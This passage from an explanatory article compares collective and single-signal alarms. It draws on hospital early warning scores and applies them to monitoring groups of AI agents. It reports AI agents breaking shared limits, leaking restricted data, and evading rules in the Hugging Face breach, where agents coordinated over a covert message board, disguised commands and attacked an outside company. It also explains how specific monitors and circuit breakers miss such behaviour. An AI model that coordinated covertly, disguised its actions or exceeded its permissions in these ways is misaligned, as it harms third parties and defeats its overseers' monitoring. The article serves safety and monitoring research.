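- review: 1 + 250p
- slow down: 10 + 100p
- stop: 100

Review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.4% and 6%, slowing down between 6% and 90%, and stopping from 90% up. The table gives the corresponding thresholds for the 20-agent example, again with 1 dangerous look in 1,000, if the monitor logs every look on which the scores are at least as probable under danger as under safety.

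| Response | Sum of scores | Safe looks that reach it | Dangerous looks that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 10.0 | 1.3% | 99% |
| Review | 11.4 | 0.54% | 97% |
| Slow down | 14.2 | 0.08% | 90% |
| Stop | 19.1 | 0.001% | 58% |

The system stops on about 1 safe look in 100,000, and 97% of dangerous looks trigger at least a review. A single alarm that stopped the system at the review threshold would interrupt more than 500 times as many safe looks.

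The milder responses have to come soon enough to help. In Gosmar and Dahl's design, monitors can flag or block a message, and a coordinating program can quarantine its sender. But the Gemma model took about nine seconds to inspect each message on a laptop. Gosmar and Dahl concluded that this was fast enough to flag messages after delivery, but too slow to check every message in a live conversation before it was delivered.

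Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared two responses to the same robot alarms. The robot either stopped and restarted the task, or paused, released what it was holding if necessary, pulled back and tried again from there. The second, milder response cut the extra cost of acting on the alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, in the two main test conditions, none of the monitors had a clearly lower cost than never intervening.

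## Hospital early warning scores

Researchers have compared alarms that combine several vital signs with alarms based on a single sign, using millions of sets of measurements from hospital patients. Nurses measure each patient's vital signs several times a day, and hospitals record who later died, had a cardiac arrest or went to intensive care. The vital signs correspond to the agents and the patient to the whole system.

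### How NEWS works

An early warning score gives each vital sign points for how far it is from normal, then adds up the points. The Royal College of Physicians in London published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012, when British hospitals were using many different scores, and revised it in 2017 as NEWS2. The points in the table come from the college's *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

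| Vital sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | up to 8, or 25 and over |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% and over | 94–95% | 92–93% | up to 91% |
| Extra oxygen | no | | yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | up to 90, or 220 and over |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | up to 40, or 131 and over |
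| Consciousness | alert | | | newly confused or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 and over | up to 35.0 |

The points put very different measurements on one scale. They also let a vital sign count as a warning whether it is too high or too low, which a sum of the raw readings could not do.

Under the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), a total score of 5 or 6 requires an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or an acute team nurse. A total of 7 or more requires an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. Both are collective thresholds on the same weighted sum. NEWS also has an individual threshold of three points on any one sign, known as a red score, which requires an urgent review whatever the total. Staff who are worried about a patient can always call for help, even if the score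 is low.

Suppose a patient has a breathing rate of 22 (2 points), a pulse of 100 (1), a systolic pressure of 105 (1) and a temperature of 38.5 (1), and is otherwise normal. The total is 5, so a clinician should come urgently, even though no single sign scores 3. A second patient breathes 25 times a minute and is otherwise normal. The total is only 3, but a clinician should also come because all 3 points are for one sign, which makes it a red score. According to the table, a patient could total 12 without a single red score.

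NEWS therefore uses both a sum and an alarm-if-any rule, like the pair of rules for the 20 agents. The total can also help staff interpret readings that are ambiguous on their own. The Royal College notes that some healthy people have a systolic pressure below 100, and that staff might suspect this if the patient is well and every other sign is normal. The same pressure is more worrying in a feverish patient who is breathing fast.

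### What the single-sign trigger adds

The points in NEWS come, with small changes, from an earlier score whose total was designed to predict death within 24 hours. *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) describes the red-score trigger instead as a practical compromise among the clinicians who developed NEWS. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues tested the trigger on 942,887 sets of vital signs from 45,678 stays at a hospital in Portsmouth, England. At the time, the hospital required staff to call a doctor at a total of 6 and had no rule for red scores.

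The table gives the odds of death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours, relative to the odds for a patient with a total score of 5.

| Total | With a red score | Without a red score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Among patients with the same total, those with a red score (3 points for one very abnormal sign) had a slightly higher risk, but the differences were not statistically significant. Patients with a total of 3 from a single sign had a quarter of the odds of patients with a total of 5, yet NEWS requires an urgent review for both.

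Alerting on total scores of 5 or more would have produced 220 calls a day and caught 2.99 patients a day before they deteriorated, or 93.6% of all patients who deteriorated. Adding the red-score trigger would have raised this to 307 calls and 3.08 patients, or 96.3%. That is one more patient about every 11 days, for nearly 1,000 extra calls. These extra patients are about 40% of those the total score alone would have missed, a large share because it would have missed so few. By the rule for setting thresholds, the trigger is worth having only if missing one of these patients is as bad as roughly 1,000 unnecessary calls.

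The total did so well partly because nurses took about 20 sets of measurements per stay. Most patients who were getting worse reached 5 at some point in the last 24 hours. When Jarvis and colleagues picked one set at random from each stay, the total detected 70.5% of dangerous sets. Adding the red score raised this to 75.2%, but it also raised the share of all sets that triggered a call from 7.5% to 11.3%.

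One kind of red score, a temperature of 35.0°C or below, did carry a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total score of 5. Jarvis and colleagues suggest keeping single-sign triggers but setting them at more extreme values. They also note that staff may have been quicker to help patients with one obviously abnormal sign, which would have made red scores look less dangerous than they are.

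A much smaller study in three Belgian hospitals found the same trigger less of a burden. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, followed 511 frail patients with a median age of 85. GEWS has narrower normal ranges than NEWS, grades extra oxygen by flow and includes pain. The table shows what happened on a 24-bed ward when they added a trigger for 3 points on any one sign to a threshold of 5. The NEWS row is calculated from their published rates.

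| Score | Extra alarms per day | Extra events caught per day | Extra alarms per extra event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geriatric score | 1.46 | 0.102 | 14 |
| NEWS | 1.66 | 0.158 | 10 |

The gap between 14 alarms and nearly 1,000 comes mainly from which outcome is counted. Of the 348 events in the Belgian study, 317 were urgent treatments, such as antibiotics for a new infection, and only 31 were deaths, moves to intensive care or moves to palliative care. Urgent treatments are far more common than cardiac arrests, so an extra alarm is more likely to be followed by one of these treatments. They are also less serious, so missing one does less harm. The trigger may perform even worse than the table suggests, because the paper's text counts only 5 events after 297 observations with a single high score, far fewer than its tables imply.

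Baeyens and colleagues recommend that a nurse who sees 3 points on one sign immediately measure all the signs again, rather than have that single score trigger the alarm. This keeps some of the benefit of the single-sign trigger and is much less of a burden than calling a doctor.

### Totals against sets of single-sign limits

Jarvis and colleagues tested a single-sign trigger only as an addition to the total. Some hospitals, especially in the United States and Australia, use the alarm-if-any rule instead of a total. Their staff call an emergency team when any one sign passes an extreme limit, such as a pulse below 40 or above 120.

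Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components*, applied NEWS and 44 sets of single-sign limits to 2.2 million sets of vital signs. With a threshold of 7, NEWS detected 44.5% of those taken in the 24 hours before death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care, at a false alarm rate of 2.6%. The single-sign limits detected between 19.6% and 71.2%, at false alarm rates from 1.5% to 28.5%. Some detected more than NEWS did at 7, but all 44 fell below the NEWS ROC curve, so lowering the NEWS threshold would have detected as many with fewer false alarms.

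Both studies used data from Portsmouth, where clinicians had developed the forerunner of NEWS. Several of the researchers had helped develop one or both scores, and some had links to the company that sold the hospital's monitoring software. A comparison by a separate group therefore matters more.

In *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested early warning scores on nearly 1.5 million stays in 28 hospitals in California and Illinois. They used the highest score each patient reached before dying, moving to intensive care or leaving. For deaths in hospital, NEWS had an AUC of 0.87 in California and 0.86 in Illinois. Between the Flags, which alerts on any single abnormal vital sign, had 0.73 and 0.74. Having few possible levels tends to lower a system's AUC, but NEWS also required staff to check the fewest patients for any given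 share of deaths detected.

The advantage of NEWS depends on the outcome being predicted. When Liu and colleagues counted moves to intensive care as well as deaths, its AUC among patients without a suspected infection fell to 0.65 and 0.62. *Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration* reports, in a smaller cohort, an AUC of 0.652 for the NEWS total and 0.569 for a high score on any single sign. But average heart rate from a continuous monitor had an AUC of 0.627 by itself, close to that of the NEWS total, which combines seven signs.

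### Two studies that favour single signs

*NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,586 patients in an emergency department in Oslo. The hospital summoned a specialist team when a single vital sign passed an extreme limit, such as a breathing rate above 40 or an oxygen saturation below 85%. These limits and all the NEWS2 thresholds poorly predicted death, admission to intensive care and critical care in the department, with every AUC below 0.7. The paper reports that the single-sign limits had the strongest association with death.

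The first two columns of numbers in this table are derived from the paper's counts for all patients. The odds ratios leave out 78 patients for whom doctors had ruled out resuscitation or intensive care.

| Alarm on arrival | Share of 154 deaths detected | False alarms among 1,432 survivors | Odds ratio for death | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single-sign limit | 51% | 29% | 1.82 | 1.69 |
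| NEWS2 above 6 | 73% | 38% | 2.77 | 1.64 |
| NEWS2 above 4 | 87% | 56% | 3.18 | 1.77 |

Before adjustment, the single-sign limits had the weakest association of the three. After adjustment, NEWS2 above 4 still had a slightly higher odds ratio than the single-sign limits, but it narrowly missed statistical significance, so the paper does not count it as an association. The three adjusted odds ratios are too close to rank. The adjustment also accounted for whether the patient had been attended by a team, given critical care or admitted to intensive care, all responses to visible illness. NEWS2 above 6 predicted death significantly better than the single-sign limits, with an AUC of 0.624 against 0.568.

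The single-sign limits had the strongest adjusted association with a more immediate outcome, critical care in the emergency department, such as intubation or drugs to raise blood pressure. Their odds ratio was 3.27, against 2.26 to 2.62 for the NEWS2 thresholds. Engebretsen and colleagues suggest that many of these patients had only one failing organ and so scored few points. If so, the result fits the 20-agent example, in which alarm-if-any beat the sum when one score rose sharply. However, any comparison between the limits and NEWS2 is hard to interpret because about half of the patients were in the top triage group, which the hospital selects using these same limits together with symptoms and staff concern.

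The second study makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes a US federal hospital where any one of 14 warning signs brings an intensive care nurse and doctor to the bedside within ten minutes. The researchers analyzed 182 such calls over about 14 months. Two thirds of the patients moved to a higher level of care, 58 of them to intensive care. Only 10 of the 182 had reached 7 points on NEWS, and 158 had 4 or fewer.

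The study included only patients for whom the single-sign system had already raised an alarm, so the data could not include anyone that system missed. A patient with a NEWS of 7 and none of the 14 signs would not appear. The researchers also gave NEWS points only for the signs that had triggered the call, although they gave each of those signs the maximum. If breathing had triggered the call for our patient with a total of 5, the patient would have scored 3, because the other three signs would not have counted. The comparison therefore largely left out the adding up of points across signs that makes NEWS a combined alarm. Nearly half of the triggering signs, including general concern about the patient, had no NEWS equivalent and earned no points, although staff using NEWS can also call for help when they are concerned.

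The hospital had three cardiac arrests in 3,554 admissions, or 0.8 per 1,000, compared with 1.4 to 11.8 in other hospitals for US veterans. With only three arrests, its true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 2.5. There was also no comparison with the hospital's rate before it adopted the system. The low rate may be partly due to the fast response and two decades of staff training, regardless of which rule triggers the calls.

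### Why the results differ

The patients in Oslo were already much sicker than those on an ordinary ward, and a score that separates sick patients from well ones is less useful when nearly every patient is sick. About 59% of the Oslo patients had a NEWS2 of 5 or more on arrival, compared with 7.5% of the randomly chosen observations in Portsmouth.

The studies also measured outcomes over different periods. The Portsmouth studies covered the next 24 hours, while Engebretsen and colleagues counted deaths up to 30 days after arrival and later deaths in hospital. Later deaths are harder to predict because a patient's pulse on arrival is less informative about a complication three weeks later. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026), an overview of 21 systematic reviews, reported that NEWS in emergency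 departments had an AUC of 0.88 for death within 24 hours, 0.86 within 48 hours and 0.77 for any death in hospital.

The level at which each system triggers a call explains much of the result from the US hospital. The hospital's 14 signs trigger a call early, and Gazmuri and colleagues compared them with the NEWS threshold for calling an emergency team. A fair test would compare the two systems at the same number of calls, as Smith and colleagues did.

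The studies probably disagree mostly because they differ in setting, outcome and activation level. Neither of the two contrary studies shows that a single-sign alarm detects more deaths than a total score at the same false alarm rate. But the Oslo results and the Portsmouth findings on low body temperature suggest that a few extreme limits on single signs are worth keeping for patients whose trouble is concentrated in one sign.

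### Most alarms are still false

Even a good total score produces mostly false alarms when deaths are rare. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* (Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 251,266 admissions to five English hospitals. Among patients not at risk of one particular kind of respiratory failure, NEWS had an AUC of 0.91 for predicting death within 24 hours.

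| NEWS threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.0% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 51.7% | 1.9% | 11.2% |

At a threshold of 5, about 19 of 20 alarms were not followed by a death within 24 hours. Some of these patients needed help for other reasons, and some may have survived because they got it. If an alarm leads to a treatment that prevents a death, the study counts the alarm as false, which Baeyens and colleagues call the treatment paradox. For example, if staff respond to ten correct alarms and save four of the patients, only six alarms will appear correct in the records.

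In *Predicting serious adverse events or a safety net* (2023), Haegdorens argues for using NEWS mainly to rule out danger. A total below 5 means a serious event in the next day is less likely. A total of 5 or more is a reason to check the patient, but it doesn't reliably predict such an event. The nurse, doctor, patient or family would then decide whether to call the emergency team.

### Prediction without a clear benefit

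A score can predict deaths well without preventing any, so to measure its benefit, researchers have to compare patients in hospitals that use it with patients in hospitals that don't.

Cochrane's *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital*, a 2021 systematic review, found 11 studies of early warning systems with response teams. Four were randomized trials, with 455,226 participants, and they gave low-certainty evidence that the systems make little or no difference to deaths in hospital. The largest trial, with 364,094 participants, measured a combined outcome of deaths, unexpected cardiac arrests and unplanned moves to intensive care. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16).

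Some reviews are more favourable. SUPPORT Summaries' *Do rapid-response systems improve clinical outcomes?* (2017) concluded from an earlier review that response teams may slightly reduce deaths and cardiac arrests outside intensive care. The overview by Pospíšil and colleagues, published in August 2026, cites a meta-analysis that found fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals introduced early warning scores, but most of the studies in that meta-analysis were not randomized. Hospitals that introduce a score often change other things at the same time, and death rates may be falling anyway. The overview still rates the effect on patients' outcomes as uncertain.

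The trials in the Cochrane review compared ordinary care with a warning system and a team. Because they did not compare a total score with single-sign limits, even a clear reduction in deaths would not have shown that adding up the signs caused it.

### From an alarm to a better outcome

An alarm helps only if someone takes the measurements, notices the score, calls for help and has a treatment that works. The overall benefit depends on multiplying the success rates of these steps. Suppose a score detects 70% of patients who would otherwise die, staff call for help for 40% of those, and treatment saves a fifth of the patients they call about. The system then prevents about 6% of the deaths (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2). Raising the detection rate to 80% would increase this only from 5.6% to 6.4%, while raising the share of calls to 80% would double it. A 6% reduction in deaths would also fall within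 the confidence interval of the large trial.

The 40% in this example is plausible. *An evaluation of the national early warning score* (Patel, Shah and Parulekar, 2017) reviewed the notes of 50 ward patients who went to intensive care at one British hospital. Only 42% of those with a NEWS of 7 or more had triggered a call to the emergency team. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff detect and report deterioration, and found that missing measurements were a recurring problem.

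Alarm fatigue can add to these losses. At Torbay Hospital in England, NEWS increased the number of patients who needed a medical review, and staff thought many of the reviews were unwarranted. *Abandoning the National Early Warning Score in our district general hospital* (Mylrea Lowndes, Mercer and Robinson, 2014) describes the resulting loss of faith in the score as potentially dangerous. On one day, NEWS classed 46 patients as high risk. The older score it was derived from classed only 36 of them as high risk, and the doctors had no clinical concerns about the other ten.

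Short warning is a smaller problem, at least for the typical patient. Among patients in the California hospitals who reached a NEWS of 6 and later died or moved to intensive care, the median time from that score to the death or transfer was 5.7 hours. But for a quarter of them it was about three hours or less, which leaves little time if the next doctor is busy. Even an accurate alarm cannot save some patients, because they are dying of illnesses that no team can reverse.

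In ordinary care, nurses also call a doctor when a patient looks ill, even without a score. NEWS therefore benefits only the patients whom nurses would otherwise have missed or reached too late.

### From one body to many agents

Because vital signs come from one body, an infection can raise temperature, pulse and breathing rate together, and a sum detects this kind of common cause well. Separate agents may have no such link, and NEWS, like any sum, would be a poor guide to dangers that depend on particular combinations of the agents' states.

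Vital signs also have scales that stay the same from one hospital to the next. A breathing rate of 12 to 20 is normal for most adults, but the infection level in the surgical simulator has no agreed normal range. The vital-sign scales still don't suit every patient. The Royal College advises against using NEWS in pregnancy, and Baeyens and colleagues had to change most of the ranges for frail older patients. NEWS2 added a second oxygen scale for patients with a certain type of respiratory failure, on the basis of clinical reasoning. When Pimentel and colleagues tested NEWS2 on patients at risk of that condition, it had a lower AUC for death within 24 hours than NEWS (0.860 versus 0.881).

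The biggest difference is that hospitals have many recorded outcomes, while most multi-agent systems have nothing comparable. Pimentel and colleagues had data on 6,871 deaths, and Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020), in *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, found 95 articles on developing or testing such scores.

Jarvis and colleagues' method for measuring the value of a second trigger is easier to transfer to multi-agent systems than their numbers. Their hospital recorded every sign but did not act on red scores, so they could count afterwards how many extra calls the trigger would have made and how many more patients it would have caught. Operators of a multi-agent system could do the same by running a collective alert silently alongside the individual alarms, then comparing both with the failures that occur.

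## Collective monitoring of AI agents

No records of groups of AI agents compare to the hospital records behind NEWS, so researchers have built artificial workplaces where they set the rules and can check after each run whether the agents broke them. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built five such workplaces and ran each with ten recent language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3.

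### Failures that no member commits alone

In one of these workplaces, five agents deal with the same customer in turn, in roles such as support, billing and retention. Each can pay compensation up to its own approval limit, and a finance role reviews larger requests. The company also caps each customer's total compensation at $40 a quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, permitted payments added up to more than the cap. Every model broke the cap in at least two of its six runs. The agents could look up earlier payments, but under stronger pressure to perform they did so less often and paid out more.

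The other four workplaces test how agents review claims, pass on information, delegate and choose a reviewer.

| Task | Failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pay compensation under a shared cap | Payments together exceed the cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Find the cause of an incident that a colleague blames on a vendor | The reviewer wrongly blames the vendor | 20% if the colleague is a vice president with power over the reviewer, 1.7% if an intern |
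| Pass on the status of a discount request | The customer's email misstates whether the company approved the discount or was considering it | 38 of 150 (25%) |
| Ask a specialist agent for data | Restricted data reaches someone without permission to see it | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Choose a reviewer for a contract | The contract goes to a reviewer without the necessary policy documents | 149 of 240 (62%) |

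The compensation case is the clearest collective hazard and a more realistic version of the shared account described earlier. In the data request, the specialist agent handed over restricted data without using the available channel to check what the requester was allowed to see. A monitor watching that agent alone could catch the failure, but only if it had access to the requester's permissions.

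Groups can also correct their members. In the discount workplace, later steps caught 60 of 96 errors before they reached the customer, so counting every error made inside the group would overstate the harm.

These runs show that recent models from several developers can obey their own limits and still break a shared one. Ma and colleagues designed each workplace to make a particular failure possible, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in real companies. Six compensation runs per model are too few to rank the models. An earlier study, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, described the same danger among agents that share computing power.

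A program can enforce a shared cap without a statistical alarm by adding up the payments and refusing any that would exceed it. After an automated repair of the compensation workplace, none of the 20 runs broke the cap. Alarms are more useful where nobody can write the rule so exactly.

### Auditing the whole record

For those cases, Ma and colleagues built an auditor, a language model that reads the record of a finished run. It maps which agents, tools and documents affected one another, looks for the point where a company rule was first broken, and cites the steps that support its finding. The auditor files a report when it concludes that the agents' interaction broke a rule, without using a combined score or numerical threshold.

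They tested it on 100 records, in 44 of which the agents had committed the failure that the workplace was built to study.

| Model used as the auditor | Target failures detected | Other records with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 of 44 | 33 of 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 of 44 | 28 of 56 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 of 44 | 22 of 56 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 18 of 44 | 10 of 56 |

The auditor may report any broken rule, and some of its extra findings are real, so the last column isn't a false alarm rate. Ma and colleagues examined 30 extra findings from the repaired workplaces and classed 28 as related risks or operational failures and two as unproven leads.

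Someone still has to read all these reports. If one run in 100 contained the target failure, the GPT-5.6 auditor would file about 58 other reports for each report of that failure. Catching 44 out of 44 is also consistent with a miss rate of nearly 7%, by the formula for small records given earlier. The auditor reads finished runs, so the company has already paid the money by the time a report arrives.

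### Averaging probabilities over a population

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, take a numerical approach. Their simulator, SWARM, gives every interaction between two agents a probability p of being beneficial. It first combines four signals into a score v between −1 and 1. Progress on the task has a weight of 0.4, while rework, objections from checkers and the other agent's engagement have 0.2 each. It then converts the score:

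p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

The main population measure, which Aiersilan and Savitt call toxicity, is the average of 1 − p over all interactions the agents accepted. Suppose agents accept ten interactions, each with a p of 0.7. A monitor that labels anything above 0.5 "safe" reports ten safe interactions, but the toxicity is 0.3, so about three of the ten will probably do harm.

However, these probabilities are not calibrated. With v limited to the range from −1 to 1, p can only lie between 0.12 and 0.88, so even a population with a perfect record has a toxicity of 0.12. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that the formula needs checking against human-labelled outcomes. Until then, toxicity can rank populations but can't estimate how many interactions are harmful.

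SWARM's main alarm, a "circuit breaker", also monitors agents individually. It freezes an agent when that agent's running toxicity passes a limit or it commits too many violations. Another component penalises pairs of agents that interact suspiciously often. Neither responds to the population average. The table shows what happened when Aiersilan and Savitt varied the breaker's limit. Welfare is the agents' total payoff.

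| Freeze limit | Population toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The strictest limit produced the lowest welfare and the highest toxicity, possibly because it froze useful agents along with harmful ones. The limits of 0.65 and 0.80 produced identical results, which suggests that no agent's toxicity reached 0.65.

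Another scenario includes agents that deliberately stay under the limits. Population toxicity was 0.353, compared with 0.300 in a baseline scenario, and every run failed the simulator's overall safety and activity criteria. The population average therefore showed a problem that the breaker didn't stop. But the breaker's limit in this scenario was 0.80, which the agents could easily stay under. A limit of 0.35 might have caught some of them.

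Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict rules cut welfare by 40% without lowering toxicity. That comparison is weak because four of the seven agents under strict rules were dishonest or opportunistic, compared with two of five in the baseline. The strict rules may have kept toxicity from rising despite the larger share of such agents.

In a companion test, one simulated agent cut its costs by 98% while the quality of its work fell. It kept passing the yes-or-no checks, but the continuous measures showed the decline. This supports keeping continuous measures, but the test involved only one agent, so it isn't evidence about collective alerts. Most of the agents in the main experiments followed fixed scripts, and none of the results include a false alarm rate or detection rate for an alarm on the population average.

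### A separate tier for the system

*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2026) sorts 20 risks into three tiers: eight for single agents, six for messages between agents, and six for the whole system. The system tier includes cascading failures and "group hallucination", in which agents confirm one another's made-up claims until they appear well supported.

TrinityGuard can test a system before release or monitor it in use. In both cases, a language model judge receives instructions for one risk and returns a verdict of violation or no violation. For the system tier, the judge reviews the whole run, including every agent's messages, tool use and recorded states. During live monitoring, each risk has a separate monitor, and any of them can raise an alert.

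The set of monitors therefore raises an alarm if any one of them does, even though each system-level monitor draws on all the agents. If 20 monitors each had a false alarm rate of 1% and erred independently, at least one would fire on 18% of safe runs. Wang and colleagues leave the judges' accuracy to future work, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

Simulated attacks targeted 300 automatically generated groups of agents in fields such as coding, logistics and scheduling. The groups withstood 6.8% of the single-agent tests, 13.2% of the message tests and 1.3% of the system tests. In four example systems written by people, the judge recorded a pass in 3 of 152 system tests.

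A pass rate near zero may mean that these systems are very fragile, but a judge that always answered "violation" would produce almost the same result. To tell the difference, the researchers would need runs that people had confirmed as safe. One of the six system risks, "insufficient monitoring", is a permanent feature of a system's design, so an alarm for it during a run adds little.

### The attack on Hugging Face

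In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and each was supposed to work alone. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

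The agents influenced one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent recognised that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

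The message board was a good target for a collective measure. The agents wrote messages as folder names in Artifactory, a store of software packages, which required only the permissions they needed to install packages. One agent creating one folder might not stand out, but within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. An alarm on the number of agents writing to the store would probably have gone off, although nobody has tested such an alarm on normal traffic.

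It is less clear that individual alarms would have failed, because OpenAI wasn't running all of them. It had deliberately left out the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, so that the tests would measure what the models could do. It also didn't run its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, on these tests. OpenAI's network security monitoring was on and raised several alerts, so *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) is only partly right that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring. The table follows OpenAI's technical report.

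| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp that the board existed or mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | Staff traced this to the tests and the message board, but advised that the tests need not stop |
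| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store under heavy use by agents | OpenAI took the store offline, closed known routes of attack and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of login credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents built a new message board on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later and calls its monitoring inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points to an alert in June, two weeks before the attack. Staff who investigated that alert found the agents' earlier message board, but OpenAI misjudged how serious it was and did not connect it with what other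 staff had already seen.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the danger was visible in the reasoning of single agents, some of which wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised. However, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, and no monitor had the benefit of those lessons in July. The monitors' usefulness also depends on how often they page staff about harmless runs.

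The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can form a dangerous group without being told to, but not that individual thresholds would have missed it. However, Anderson points to other research in which monitors that follow one agent at a time catch less harmful work when several agents divide it up.

Any monitor, individual or collective, also needs records that the agents can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

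OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule suits collective alerts because staff can pause the activity without first identifying an agent at fault.

### Dividing an alert among the agents

Responders still have to find the cause of an alert. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a way to do this in simulations. They define an extreme event as the moment when a measure of the whole system's risk first passes a threshold. They then divide the risk among all the actions the agents had taken by then, using the Shapley value, a game theory method for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it.

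Suppose two agents, A and B, trigger a collective alert with a threshold of 13. The investigators re-run the simulation with each agent's action either kept or replaced with a safe one.

| Actions left in place | Combined measure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| A's only | 5 |
| B's only | 3 |
| Both | 14 |

Neither action comes close to the threshold without the other. A's contribution depends on the order in which the investigators restore the actions. Restoring A's action first raises the measure by 3, from 2 to 5. Restoring it after B's raises the measure by 11, from 3 to 14. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

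A's share = ½ × (5 − 2) + ½ × (14 − 3) = 7

B's share = ½ × (3 − 2) + ½ × (14 − 5) = 5

The shares add up to 12, the whole rise from 2 to 14. Summing an agent's shares over all its actions gives its total, and summing the shares at each time step shows when the risk arose.

If the combined measure is a plain sum, each agent's share is its score minus the score it would have had with a safe action, so the calculation needs no re-runs. For other measures, the number of re-runs grows very quickly with the number of actions. Ten agents acting 30 times each take 300 actions, which form 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Tang and colleagues therefore sample the orders at random, but 1,000 samples still require about 300,000 evaluations for a single event. In tests with four agents and five time steps, which were small enough to calculate exactly, the sampled shares were usually very close to the true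 ones.

The researchers applied the method to a simulated economy, a financial market and a social network, using five language models. To check the shares, they replaced the ten actions that had the highest shares and measured how much the final risk fell. The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-4o mini.

| How the ten actions were chosen | Economy | Market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
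| At random | 8% | 1% | 15% |
| By asking a language model (better of two methods) | 14% | 5% | 17% |
| By AgenTracer, an earlier re-run method | 27% | 22% | 39% |
| By Shapley value | 45% | 60% | 40% |

Asking a language model which actions were to blame worked little better than choosing at random. The Shapley method did best in most settings, though not all. With Qwen-Plus in the economy, replacing the top three actions raised the risk by 32%. Each setting covers only five events.

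Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents usually drives extreme events. They base this on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, which had averages between 0.33 and 0.61. Ten agents would have a coefficient of 0.4 if six of them shared all the risk equally, so "small subset" is too strong for many of these results. Responders who dealt only with the top agent would often leave most of the risk in place.

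The timing results are more useful for designing alarms. In the economy, most of the risk had built up long before the event, typically before the run was half over. In the social network, it built up almost at the last step, which would leave little time to respond. But the investigators calculated these times afterwards, and a live monitor might not have detected the early risk.

### Why a share is not blame

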